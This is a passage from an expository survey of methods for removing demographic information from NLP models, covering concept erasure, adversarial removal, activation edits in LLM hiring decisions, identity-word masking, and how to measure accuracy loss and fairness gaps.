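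The second experiment left the last layer unchanged. The researchers gave Llama models openings such as "the plumber wanted that" and measured the odds of continuing with "he" rather than "she". "Plumber" suggests a man only by stereotype, whereas "waiter" and "waitress" state the person's gender. The table shows how much a one-point increase in each kind of association, stereotyped or stated, multiplied the odds of "he". A value of 1 means no effect.

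| | Llama 2 7B, stereotype | Llama 2 7B, fact | Llama 3 8B, stereotype | Llama 3 8B, fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three methods removed the stereotype and slightly overcorrected. SPLICE kept the most factual information, but it strengthened the factual effect in one model and weakened it in the other, so preserving the covariance did not leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLICE sometimes fails in a network's middle layers, and that they have no theory of when it should outperform LEACE.

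### Tweets in two dialects

Shao, Ziser and Cohen tested SAL on the sentiment of tweets in African American English and Standard American English. DeepMoji, a network trained to predict emojis, converted the tweets into vectors. The dataset uses the demographics of users' neighbourhoods as a proxy for their race, so the group labels are approximate.

Every training set had equal numbers of positive and negative tweets, but the researchers varied how closely dialect and sentiment were linked. In the most unbalanced set, 80% of the positive tweets were in African American English and 80% of the negative tweets were in Standard American English. The test set was balanced. The gap is the difference in true positive rate between the two dialects, where the true positive rate is the share of positive tweets that the classifier recognised.

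| Positive training tweets in African American English | Accuracy before | Accuracy after SAL | Gap before | Gap after SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 76% | 14 points | 11 points |
| 60% | 75% | 75% | 22 points | 9 points |
| 70% | 74% | 74% | 31 points | 11 points |
| 80% | 72% | 72% | 40 points | 18 points |

(For the 70% set, the published table gives a gap of 11 points but a reduction of 15, which would leave 16.)

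The imbalance nearly tripled the gap but lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so a developer who monitored only accuracy could have missed the problem. SAL removed about half the gap or more in the unbalanced sets without lowering accuracy. It helped little with balanced training data, so most of the 14-point gap there must have another cause. Perhaps DeepMoji represents sentiment less clearly in one of the dialects.

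These results come from removing two directions. Removing only one barely changed the gap, even though the averages of two groups differ in only one direction. The first direction probably reflected what all the tweets had in common, which can happen if the overall average isn't subtracted from the vectors first.

An older method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier to predict the group, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats. On the most unbalanced set, it cut the gap to 1 point but lowered accuracy to 52%. A classifier that guesses at random has no gap, so a small gap is hard to interpret without the accuracy.

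#### Erasure can overcorrect

Unbalanced data can also tilt the group direction towards sentiment. Suppose sentiment is on the first axis and group on the second, with positive and negative texts from A at (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and those from B at (1, −1) and (−1, −1). If 80% of the positive texts come from A and 80% of the negative ones from B, the group averages are (0.6, 1) and (−0.6, −1), and the line between them runs partly along the sentiment axis.

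Removing this direction leaves positive texts from A at 0.34 on the remaining axis and those from B at 1.37. The boundary between positive and negative is at 0, so a classifier will miss more positive texts from A than from B. A linear leakage test on the unbalanced data would find no leakage, because the two groups have the same overall average.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes hiding the group across the whole dataset from hiding it among examples with the same task label. A developer who wants equal true positive rates should check that the group is hidden within each label, or estimate the group direction from a sample balanced by both group and sentiment.

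### When a new classifier finds the group again

Adversarial removal trains the network to hide the group from the start. One part, the encoder, produces the vector. A second part predicts sentiment from it, and a third, the adversary, tries to predict the group. Training rewards the encoder when the sentiment prediction succeeds and the adversary fails:

encoder's loss = sentiment loss − λ × adversary's loss

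The number λ sets how much weight hiding the group receives.

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg tried this on 166,000 tweets in the same two dialects. They labeled sentiment using emojis, which they then deleted from the tweets. By the end of training, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, no better than guessing. But when they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same design on the same data, it identified the dialect 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% on new tweets. Without adversarial training, the figure was 64.5%, so the method had hidden some of the information. Sentiment accuracy fell from 67.4% to 64.7%.

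The team found no sign that the encoder had just memorised how to hide the dialect in its training tweets. The tweets that still revealed the dialect contained rarer words, which the encoder may have seen too seldom to learn to hide. The new classifier probably also had an easier task than the adversary, because its input stayed fixed while the adversary's kept changing. Using five adversaries reduced the leak to 54.8% but lowered sentiment accuracy to 63.8%.

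The adversary's own score is therefore no evidence that the group is hidden. To check this, a developer needs to train a new classifier on the finished vectors, as in the leakage test on text.

Jaiswal and Provost (2021), in *Human-Imitating Metrics for Training and Evaluating Privacy Preserving Emotion Recognition Models*, cite earlier evidence that models trained to predict emotion also encode demographic information. They found that some common methods for hiding this information did not match people's judgements of whether a model protected privacy.

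### What the guarantees cover

The proofs for LEACE and SAL cover only linear classifiers. If the texts from group A form a ring centred on those from group B, both groups have the same average, so there is no group direction to remove, but a classifier that uses distance from the centre can still separate them. Shao, Ziser and Cohen found a similar problem in word embeddings. When they removed two directions, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated and female-associated words fell from 100% to 50.2%, but nonlinear classifiers could still separate them after 30 directions were removed.

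The guarantee is incomplete even for linear classifiers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that when two groups have equal averages, a linear score can still be informative about group membership, as measured by AUC. For example, suppose every text from group A scores 0, while 90% of texts from group B score −1 and 10% score 9. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression on this score learns nothing about the group. But a random text from A outscores a random text from B 90% of the time, so the AUC is 0.9.

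Newer methods also try to stop nonlinear classifiers from detecting the group. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested earlier methods on the dialect tweets and online biographies. After the best of these methods was applied, classifiers could still predict the group with accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Their own method, Obliviator, transforms the vectors in stages to minimise a measure of statistical dependence that is zero only if the vector and the group are independent. It brought the accuracy of the nonlinear classifiers they tried close to chance. Hiding race reduced sentiment accuracy more when the training tweets were more unbalanced.

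Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train one network to produce an erased vector and another to reconstruct the original vector from the erased vector and the group label. If the erased vector is independent of the group and the reconstruction is perfect, no classifier of any kind can recover the group from the erased vector, which keeps all the other information.

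Ordinary training only approximates these conditions. The proof also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the group, which is false for biographies because men and women are not equally common in every occupation. The method still worked well on BERT's vectors for the biographies, lowering gender prediction accuracy to about 56%, close to chance, while keeping occupation accuracy at about 74%. At the same level of erasure, occupation accuracy with Obliviator was at most 61%, even when it used occupation labels. But Simai and colleagues warn that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee".

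### Editing a language model while it runs

A large language model produces a new vector for every token in every layer, so the developer has to remove the group from all of them. Karvonen and Marks, whose anti-bias instructions failed once the hiring prompts became realistic, had more success with this approach. They ran four open-weight models on a synthetic set of decisions about people and averaged the vectors for each race and gender. The difference between two averages, after rescaling, gave each direction u. The edited version of a vector v is

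v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' positions along u. The model therefore treats everyone as halfway between the groups. The researchers chose the midpoint because setting the position to zero damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

Editing typically reduced the difference in interview rates to less than 1 percentage point, and always to less than 2.5 points. The average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points in settings without bias. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the models lost between 0.1 points (Mistral Small 24B) and 3.7 points (Gemma-3 12B).

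The method also worked when college affiliation served as a proxy for race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse are historically Black colleges, while Georgetown and Emory have mostly White students. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. Editing removed most of this preference, even though the race direction came from a separate dataset that did not use colleges to signal race. This suggests that the models represent inferred race in much the same way as stated race.

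Equal decisions don't show that the model ignores the group. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant differences in hiring rates between demographic groups, but the internal signals that influence hiring still differed. A different prompt might turn those differences into biased decisions.

Reducing bias may not require removing the concept from the model. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) switched off selected internal features of the Gemma-2 9B model. In one case, removing features that linked gender with names reduced bias about professions by 6% and slightly improved the model's accuracy at predicting demographics from names. This approach abandons unawareness, since the model can still recognise the group, but it could preserve information that a legitimate task needs.

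### Side effects on other biases

The directions a model uses to represent groups can overlap with each other as well as with sentiment. If a model represents race and religion along similar directions, removing one also changes how the model represents the other.

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, measured such effects in ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They targeted one kind of bias at a time (gender, race, religion or profession) and then tested for all four. Two of their techniques removed a direction, one from the second-to-last layer and the other from the last five layers. A third edited the model's weights, and a fourth added an instruction to the prompt.

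Their test, StereoSet, offers a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated continuation of a sentence. The overall score is

score = L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

L is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful continuation to the unrelated one, and S is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite. A model that always prefers the meaningful continuation and favors neither the stereotype nor its opposite scores 100.

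The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of the experiments. Scores for the other three biases worsened significantly in 31.5% of the tests. The score also falls when the model becomes less coherent, so not all of these declines necessarily mean more bias. For example, targeting race lowered the score for professions by an average of 3.2 points, and some of that drop may reflect lost coherence.

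Even on the biases they targeted, the direction-removing techniques reduced the preference for stereotypes in only 35% of runs when applied to one layer and 42.5% when applied to five, compared with 72.5% for editing the weights. Chand and colleagues estimated the directions from contrasting phrases such as "He is" and "She is", which may explain part of the difference from Karvonen and Marks's results. StereoSet also has only 78 examples about religion, and critics have questioned whether its sentences measure harmful stereotypes. The percentages may therefore not apply to a carefully fitted method on a larger model.

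Developers have good reason to test groups they did not target. Karvonen and Marks edited only race and gender, and did not test disability. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found that language models favoured female and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones, and that training models to follow instructions strengthened these effects. A model with its race and gender directions removed could therefore still penalise disabled applicants.

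### Group labels for a model that should not know the group

To make a model unaware of people's groups, most of these methods require the developer to know some people's groups, or at least to have a list of words or phrases that represent each group. A developer who cannot legally collect such data may be unable to use these methods.

A developer needs group labels only to fit LEACE and can then apply it to unlabelled texts. Shao, Ziser and Cohen repeated the tweet experiment with group labels for only 5,000 of the 100,000 training tweets. Accuracy fell by at most 1 point, and the gaps after erasure were 9 to 17 points, similar to those with all the labels. Karvonen and Marks used synthetic examples, so they needed no data about real people.

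*Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* replaces the labels with people's descriptions of themselves. Shao and colleagues trained models to predict whether answers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, were helpful. They converted each answer and its author's profile into vectors, then removed from the answer vectors the 50 directions that varied most closely with the profiles. The table shows selected results, averaged over three models, for this method and for SAL, which used the actual group labels. The gap combines the differences between groups in how often the model correctly recognised helpful and unhelpful answers.

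| Group and site | Accuracy: original | With labels | With profiles | Gap: original | With labels | With profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country, Stack Overflow | 67.4% | 66.8% | 65.1% | 11.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Country, English | 59.3% | 59.5% | 57.8% | 10.1 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| Reputation, Mathematics | 64.0% | 62.7% | 62.1% | 11.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Gender, Super User | 58.8% | 59.1% | 58.1% | 11.6 | 11.6 | 10.4 |
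| Gender, Stack Overflow | 56.7% | 56.1% | 54.3% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Profiles often worked at least as well as labels, but usually reduced accuracy more. The comparison isn't quite even, because the profile method removed more directions. Removing 50 random directions changed most of the gaps only slightly, so the profiles did help to find relevant directions. They helped much less with gender, perhaps because people on these sites write more about their jobs and locations.

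The researchers still needed group labels to measure the gaps, and they inferred gender by matching display names against lists of baby names. On Stack Overflow, erasure widened the gender gap from 0.3 to 1.5 points, a change that a developer with profiles but no group labels could not have detected.

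## Judging the loss of accuracy

Hiding identity words often lowers a model's score on its test set. The score measures agreement with the annotators, so a model loses points when it stops repeating their mistakes as well as when it makes its own. A developer who treats the whole drop as accuracy lost for the sake of fairness may therefore overestimate the loss.

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 texts, and 200 of them mention a certain group. The annotators wrongly marked 40 of these 200 as negative and labelled everything else correctly. A model that copies the labels scores 100% against them but is right about only 96% of the texts. A model that ignores the group and rates every text correctly scores 96% against the labels. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that ignoring the group had lowered accuracy by 4 points.

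Real models are somewhere in between. A masked model might avoid all 40 of the annotators' mistakes and make 20 of its own on other texts. It would score 94% on the labels and have a true accuracy of 98%. Another could also score 94% by repeating all 40 mistakes and adding 60 new ones, for a true accuracy of 90%. With two classes and 4% of the labels wrong, a model that scores 94% can have a true accuracy anywhere from 90% to 98%.

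Checking this on real data requires two sets of labels, one closer to the truth than the other, and few datasets have both. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, used records of 856 students that included both people's guesses about how well each student would do at school and the actual results. They trained models on the guesses with a range of fairness methods. The fairer models were less accurate when scored against the guesses but more accurate when scored against the actual results, where the methods that had looked best on the guesses did worse.

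The dataset is small and contains no text, and most of the methods equalise outcomes between groups instead of hiding group membership. The experiment is good evidence about how to measure accuracy, but it can't show how much masking reduces it.

A fairness method can make a model worse at its task, so *How to be fair?* (2024) goes a little too far in calling the trade-off between fairness and accuracy false. It argues this because researchers measure both on data that they assume to be biased. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) shows mathematically that fairness methods can improve true accuracy when the training data are biased, but only if the method suits the bias. In its examples, reweighting the data so that both groups had equal shares of positive labels worked, but requiring equal shares of positive predictions from a model trained on the unchanged data did not.

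### Three kinds of loss

The test score can drop for three reasons at once. The model can no longer copy biased labels, it lacks the real information that identity words carried, and it lacks whatever else the method removed with them.

To find out how much of the drop in accuracy comes from copying, the developer needs new labels for part of the test set. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) notes that fairness papers often admit that their labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias. If the name should make no difference to the task, new annotators can rate the texts with a neutral name in its place. If the name matters, the annotators need to see it, and the developer can instead recruit them from both inside and outside the group.

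The developer then trains one model with only the listed identity words masked, and another with equally many random words masked. The random words should be about as common as the identity words and have the same parts of speech. Otherwise most of them will be words like "the" and "of", which hardly matter. Here is an invented set of results, in which the crude method might be semantic blinding or dropping whole texts:

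| Model | Score on original labels | Score on new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 90% | 86% |
| Random words masked | 89% | 85% |
| Identity words masked | 84% | 84% |
| Crude method | 78% | 77% |

The crude method lowers accuracy by 12 points on the biased labels and by 9 on the new labels, so 3 of the 12 points were accuracy gained by copying biased labels. On the new labels, masking the identity words lowers accuracy by 2 points and masking random words lowers it by 1, which leaves 1 point for the information in the identity words. The other 8 of the 9 points were lost because of everything else the crude method removed. This split is approximate, because the effects can overlap and every score contains some random error.

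Published results rarely allow this calculation. Plisiecki found a 17-point loss from semantic blinding on Reddit comments but measured it only against the original labels, so we can't tell how much of it reflects the annotators' bias. Accuracy hardly changed with NLPGuard or with invented names, but a gain from better data could have offset a real loss.

The results for D-BIAS come closest to a test with two sets of labels. The method slightly lowered accuracy on human-labelled comments but raised it on template sentences, whose labels were correct by construction. Biased labels would produce this pattern, though real comments and templates also differ in other ways.

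### When a model needs the identity word

Some tasks depend on identity words by definition. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) contrasts "I hate women", which is hateful, with "I hate pizza", which isn't.

*HateCheck* (2020), a set of 29 tests for hate speech models, can show whether a mask has removed too much. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, and the other eleven contain sentences that are not hateful but differ as little as possible from ones that are, such as "I love immigrants" instead of "I hate immigrants". Some of these eleven contain abuse of targets that are not protected groups. A model should still be able to pass all the tests if the mask gives protected groups their own token, but not if the mask deletes the target.

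Identity words can matter even in sentences that aren't openly hateful. In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) give the example "You are so smart for a woman", which is an insult although its only emotional word is positive. "Muslims are grieving" is negative but harmless.

The same study shows that a classifier can rely on these words too much. The team tested a toxicity model that its developers had already trained to reduce bias. They shifted the model's internal representations of 1,000 random tweets slightly towards sentences such as "They are terrible" and counted how often the toxicity score rose. It rose for 87% of the tweets on average when the adjective was very negative, and for none when it was neutral or positive. But when the sentences named a group instead of using "they", neutral and sometimes even positive adjectives raised the scores for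 some types of toxicity. Masking would stop group names from wrongly raising the score, but it would also hide what makes the remark about the smart woman an insult.

#### Reclaimed slurs

The meaning of a reclaimed slur depends on who is speaking, since members of a group may use with pride a word that others use as abuse. In *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026) describe a competition they organised to detect reclaimed uses in 4,983 posts about LGBTQ+ topics in Italian, Spanish and English. A moderation system that mistakes these uses for abuse may silence the people it is supposed to protect.

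One task provided only the post, and another added the author's biography. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, had a language model use the post and biography to guess whether the author was affiliated with the LGBTQ+ community. They trained one network on these guesses and combined it with another that detected reclaimed slurs. On their development data, the combination's macro F1 was 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for a single network. Neither difference was statistically significant.

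This doesn't show that information about the author is useless, because the single network also received the biographies. Testing that would require training the network without them. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge that guessing people's sexual orientation also raises problems of privacy and stereotyping.

The correct label is uncertain for many of these posts. Five people labelled each one, and their agreement was 0.60 in Italian, 0.30 in Spanish and 0.16 in English, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A small loss of accuracy on the English labels would be hard to interpret.

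#### Emotions that depend on the person

Many readers would feel grief at "Mandela has died" and relief at "Pinochet has died". Masking the names makes the sentences identical, which removes information a model needs to predict readers' emotions, but not information it needs to identify the emotion expressed in the wording. The developer should determine which of these the labels measure before treating any drop in accuracy as a disadvantage of masking.

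### Recognising real differences between groups

General-purpose language models face many questions whose right answer depends on which group is involved. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) presents a test made up of 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets. Four sets contain factual questions, such as whether a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews (under US law, it may). The other four contain questions that depend on values, such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party.

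In each set, 1,000 questions call for distinguishing between two groups and 1,000 call for treating them the same. The team calculated two scores:

difference awareness = A / 1,000

contextual awareness = A / (A + F)

A is the number of questions on which the model correctly distinguishes between the groups. F is the number on which it picks one group although it should treat them the same. Suppose a model has A = 700 and F = 300, and its contextual awareness and difference awareness are both 0.70. If an instruction to be unbiased lowered A to 400 and F to 100, contextual awareness would rise to 0.80, but difference awareness would fall to 0.40.

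The team ran its new tests on ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o had scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on older fairness tests, but they seldom exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. The older tests could not have revealed this weakness. Of the 37 the team reviewed, 32 give a model a higher score for treating every group the same.

The researchers also tried four anti-bias instructions on three of the larger models. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, and fell most on the questions about values. Some answers about facts changed too. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was. Instructions that encouraged distinctions generally led the models to distinguish between groups where they shouldn't.

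The questions about values have no neutral answer key. One set assumes that employers should make a greater effort to recruit underrepresented groups, and someone who rejects this would count some of the "errors" as correct. The factual questions are stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues tested instructions rather than masking, but masking would do worse on these questions because it would make the answers "Presbyterians" and "Reform Jews" identical.

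### When failing to notice race increases bias

A model that doesn't recognise race may also fail to avoid stereotypes about it. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. They wrote 9,232 prompts. In the direct prompts, they asked the model how far it agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". In the indirect prompts, they only asked it to pair the words.

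| | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: agrees with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Indirect: pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% |

An unbiased model would score close to 0% on the direct prompts and 50% on the indirect ones. Alignment nearly eliminated the stereotype when the question was openly about race but strengthened it when the question was ambiguous. When the indirect prompts used names such as "DeShawn" and "Jake" instead, the aligned model made the stereotyped pairing only 38.5% of the time.

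Sun and colleagues suspected that the aligned model represented "black" and "white" as colours, so its training against racial stereotypes had no effect. To test this on the smaller 8B model, they took its internal representation of "black" or "white" from an indirect prompt and inserted it into a question about whether a blank word referred to race or colour. In the aligned model, this raised the probability of "colour" by 0.188 more than that of "race". In the unaligned model, the two were almost equal. Representations of names pushed the aligned model strongly towards "race".

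The team then made the 8B model treat the words as racial. Replacing the words' representations with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white" reduced the share of stereotyped pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Training the model on 431 examples in which the words referred to race reduced it to 42.4%. The effect was strongest when the team changed the model's early layers.

The replacement experiment is the cleaner test of the explanation, because the training examples also described racial inequality and may have taught the model more than the meaning of two words. The researchers count pairing "black" with "guilty" as racial bias because a reader could plausibly take it that way, but this is debatable if the model represents "black" as a colour. They studied only Llama 3 models and only word associations, so the results don't show that recognising race would make a model's decisions fairer.

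Masking works differently, since a model can't favour "white" over "black" if both words become the same token. But the finding strengthens the concern that hiding explicit mentions of race but leaving the writer's dialect could make a model less cautious.

### Using the group to correct a biased input

Knowing the group can make a model both fairer and more accurate when an input is biased and the outcome is not. Google PAIR's *Hidden Bias*, an interactive article, describes a college that predicts students' grades from an interviewer's ratings. The interviewer judges students well but underrates those from poor families. Suppose the ratings of low-income students are always 10 points too low, and each row of this table represents equally many students:

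| Income | True grade | Rating | Prediction from the rating alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 60 | 65 |
| High | 70 | 70 | 75 |
| High | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Low | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Low | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| Low | 80 | 70 | 75 |

A model given each student's income learns to add 10 points to the low-income ratings and predicts every grade correctly. Without income, its best prediction is the average grade of everyone with the same rating. A rating of 60, for example, could mean a true grade of 60 or 70, so the model predicts 65.

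The average error is now 3.3 points. The model overestimates high-income students' grades by that amount on average and underestimates low-income students' grades by the same amount. If the college admits everyone with a predicted grade of at least 70, it accepts the high-income student whose true grade is 70 and rejects the low-income student with the same true grade.

#### Family history and cancer

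Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, found a similar problem in medical data. They predicted colorectal cancer over ten years in 77,836 Black and White adults. A reported family history of the disease raised the odds of cancer by 74% among White participants but made no difference among Black participants. The likely reason is that Black participants' family histories were less complete. They reported a family history less often, although they developed the cancer slightly more often, and more of them didn't know whether they had one.

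A model without race gave the same weight to the absence of a reported family history for everyone. It underestimated the risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White ones. Adding race corrected most of these errors, and the share of Black participants in the half with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. But overall performance, measured by AUC, rose only from 0.606 to 0.613. A developer who looked at AUC alone would have thought that race hardly mattered, even though including it changed who might be offered screening.

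Using race in medical formulas has also harmed patients. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes one that raised estimates of kidney function by about 16% for Black patients, on the theory that they had more muscle. The higher estimates delayed diagnoses and made patients wait longer to qualify for transplants. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that several medical societies have acted to end the use of race in clinical algorithms.

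A correction needs a trustworthy outcome to learn from. The cancer model learned its correction from recorded cases of cancer, whereas the kidney formula relied on a doubtful theory about muscle. Zink and colleagues warn that adding race may not help when the outcome itself is biased. This is often the case for sentiment models trained on annotators' ratings. If the ratings are biased against a group, including group identity helps the model copy the bias. The moods that TalkLife users chose for their own posts would be a better basis for correcting a model that misreads men.

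### The case for equal treatment

The opposing view is that a fair process must not use a person's group, even to improve the result. In the college example, two students with the same interview rating would get different predictions because of their parents' income. The correction is exact only because the invented interviewer underrates every poor student by the same amount. A real interviewer would underrate some more than others, so an average correction would give some students too much and others too little. The correction also requires the college to collect sensitive information, which someone could misuse.

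US federal law generally supports this view, though with many exceptions, and Wang and colleagues note that the law has recently moved further towards treating everyone the same. Nejadgholi and colleagues cite the case against Harvard's admissions policy, in which the plaintiffs argued that the university gave less weight to the achievements of Asian American applicants. The adjusted cancer model also weighs the same fact differently by race, since a reported family history counts for White patients but hardly at all for Black patients.

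Much of the disagreement is about what it means to treat people the same. Supporters of unawareness compare people with the same recorded information, while supporters of correction compare people with the same true grade or risk. If the records are less reliable for one group, no imperfect prediction can generally satisfy both. Better records would remove the conflict, so the college could replace the interviewer, and clinics could ask every patient about family history more carefully. Until then, a developer who is not allowed to use group membership in predictions may still be able to use it in testing, to find out whom the unaware model misjudges.

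### Removing some pathways and keeping others

A causal approach offers a middle option between using the group everywhere and hiding it completely. The developer draws a diagram of how the group affects the outcome and decides which causal paths are acceptable. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) applies this approach to invented profiles of job applicants. Its example allows sex to affect salary through education but not directly.

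Suppose men's average salary in the source data is $10,000 higher than women's. Of this gap, $6,000 is a direct effect of sex, $3,000 comes through education, and $1,000 is there because the men are older. Removing only the direct effect leaves a gap of $4,000. Equalising the average salaries would also erase the part due to education, which the developer wanted to keep.

The method, CFG, identifies the attributes that a prompt mentions or requests and uses survey data to estimate how they are related. It then obtains a causal diagram, asks the user which effects to remove, and adjusts the data accordingly. Finally, it draws the missing attributes, such as salary, from the adjusted data, and the language model only writes a story around them.

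Okanović and colleagues tested CFG with four language models on three US surveys and an artificial population. When they removed every effect, the 95% interval for the remaining gap between groups included zero in all 20 comparisons. When they allowed the effect through education, a larger gap remained, as intended.

CFG needs representative data and a correct diagram, and its developers warn that experts may have to correct diagrams proposed by a language model. It also can't determine which routes are acceptable. If women have less education because colleges turned them away, allowing the route through education preserves that discrimination.

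The experiments tested profile generation, so they don't show that the method works for classifying existing text. A sentiment model would need a diagram that separates a group's effect on what people write from its effect on how annotators rate it. Both effects reach the model through the same labels, so separating them would again require better labels for some texts.

### What to report

An overall accuracy figure can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose 60 of the 200 texts about the group in the opening example are truly negative. The model that copies the annotators labels 100 of the 200 negative, including all 60 that truly are. Its precision on negative labels for the group is therefore only 60%, although its overall accuracy is 96%.

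A developer should therefore report accuracy, as well as precision and recall for every class within every group, before and after hiding the identity words. These figures should cover both the original labels and any new ones. If the model refuses some texts, the developer should also report how many and from which groups, because leaving those texts out can make the remaining results look better.

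Each figure also needs a measure of uncertainty. When both models rate the same n texts, only the texts on which one is right and the other wrong affect the difference in accuracy. If the original model alone is right on b texts and the masked model alone on c, then

loss of accuracy = (b − c) / n

standard error = √[ b + c − (b − c)² / n ] / n

With n = 1,000, b = 50 and c = 30, the loss is 2 points with a standard error of 0.9, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 3.7 points. If the developer treated the two scores as if they came from separate sets of texts, the interval would be about −0.7 to 4.7 points, and the developer might wrongly conclude that there was no clear loss.

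Results for small groups are much less certain. If a model finds 80% of 60 negative texts about a group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 90%. Narrowing that to plus or minus 5 points would take about 250 such texts.

These intervals account for the choice of test texts but not for variation from retraining. When Tedeschini and Fasulo trained their single Spanish network five times with different random starting points, its macro F1 had a standard deviation of more than 0.03. A developer who trains each version only once could mistake a difference of that size for a loss caused by masking.
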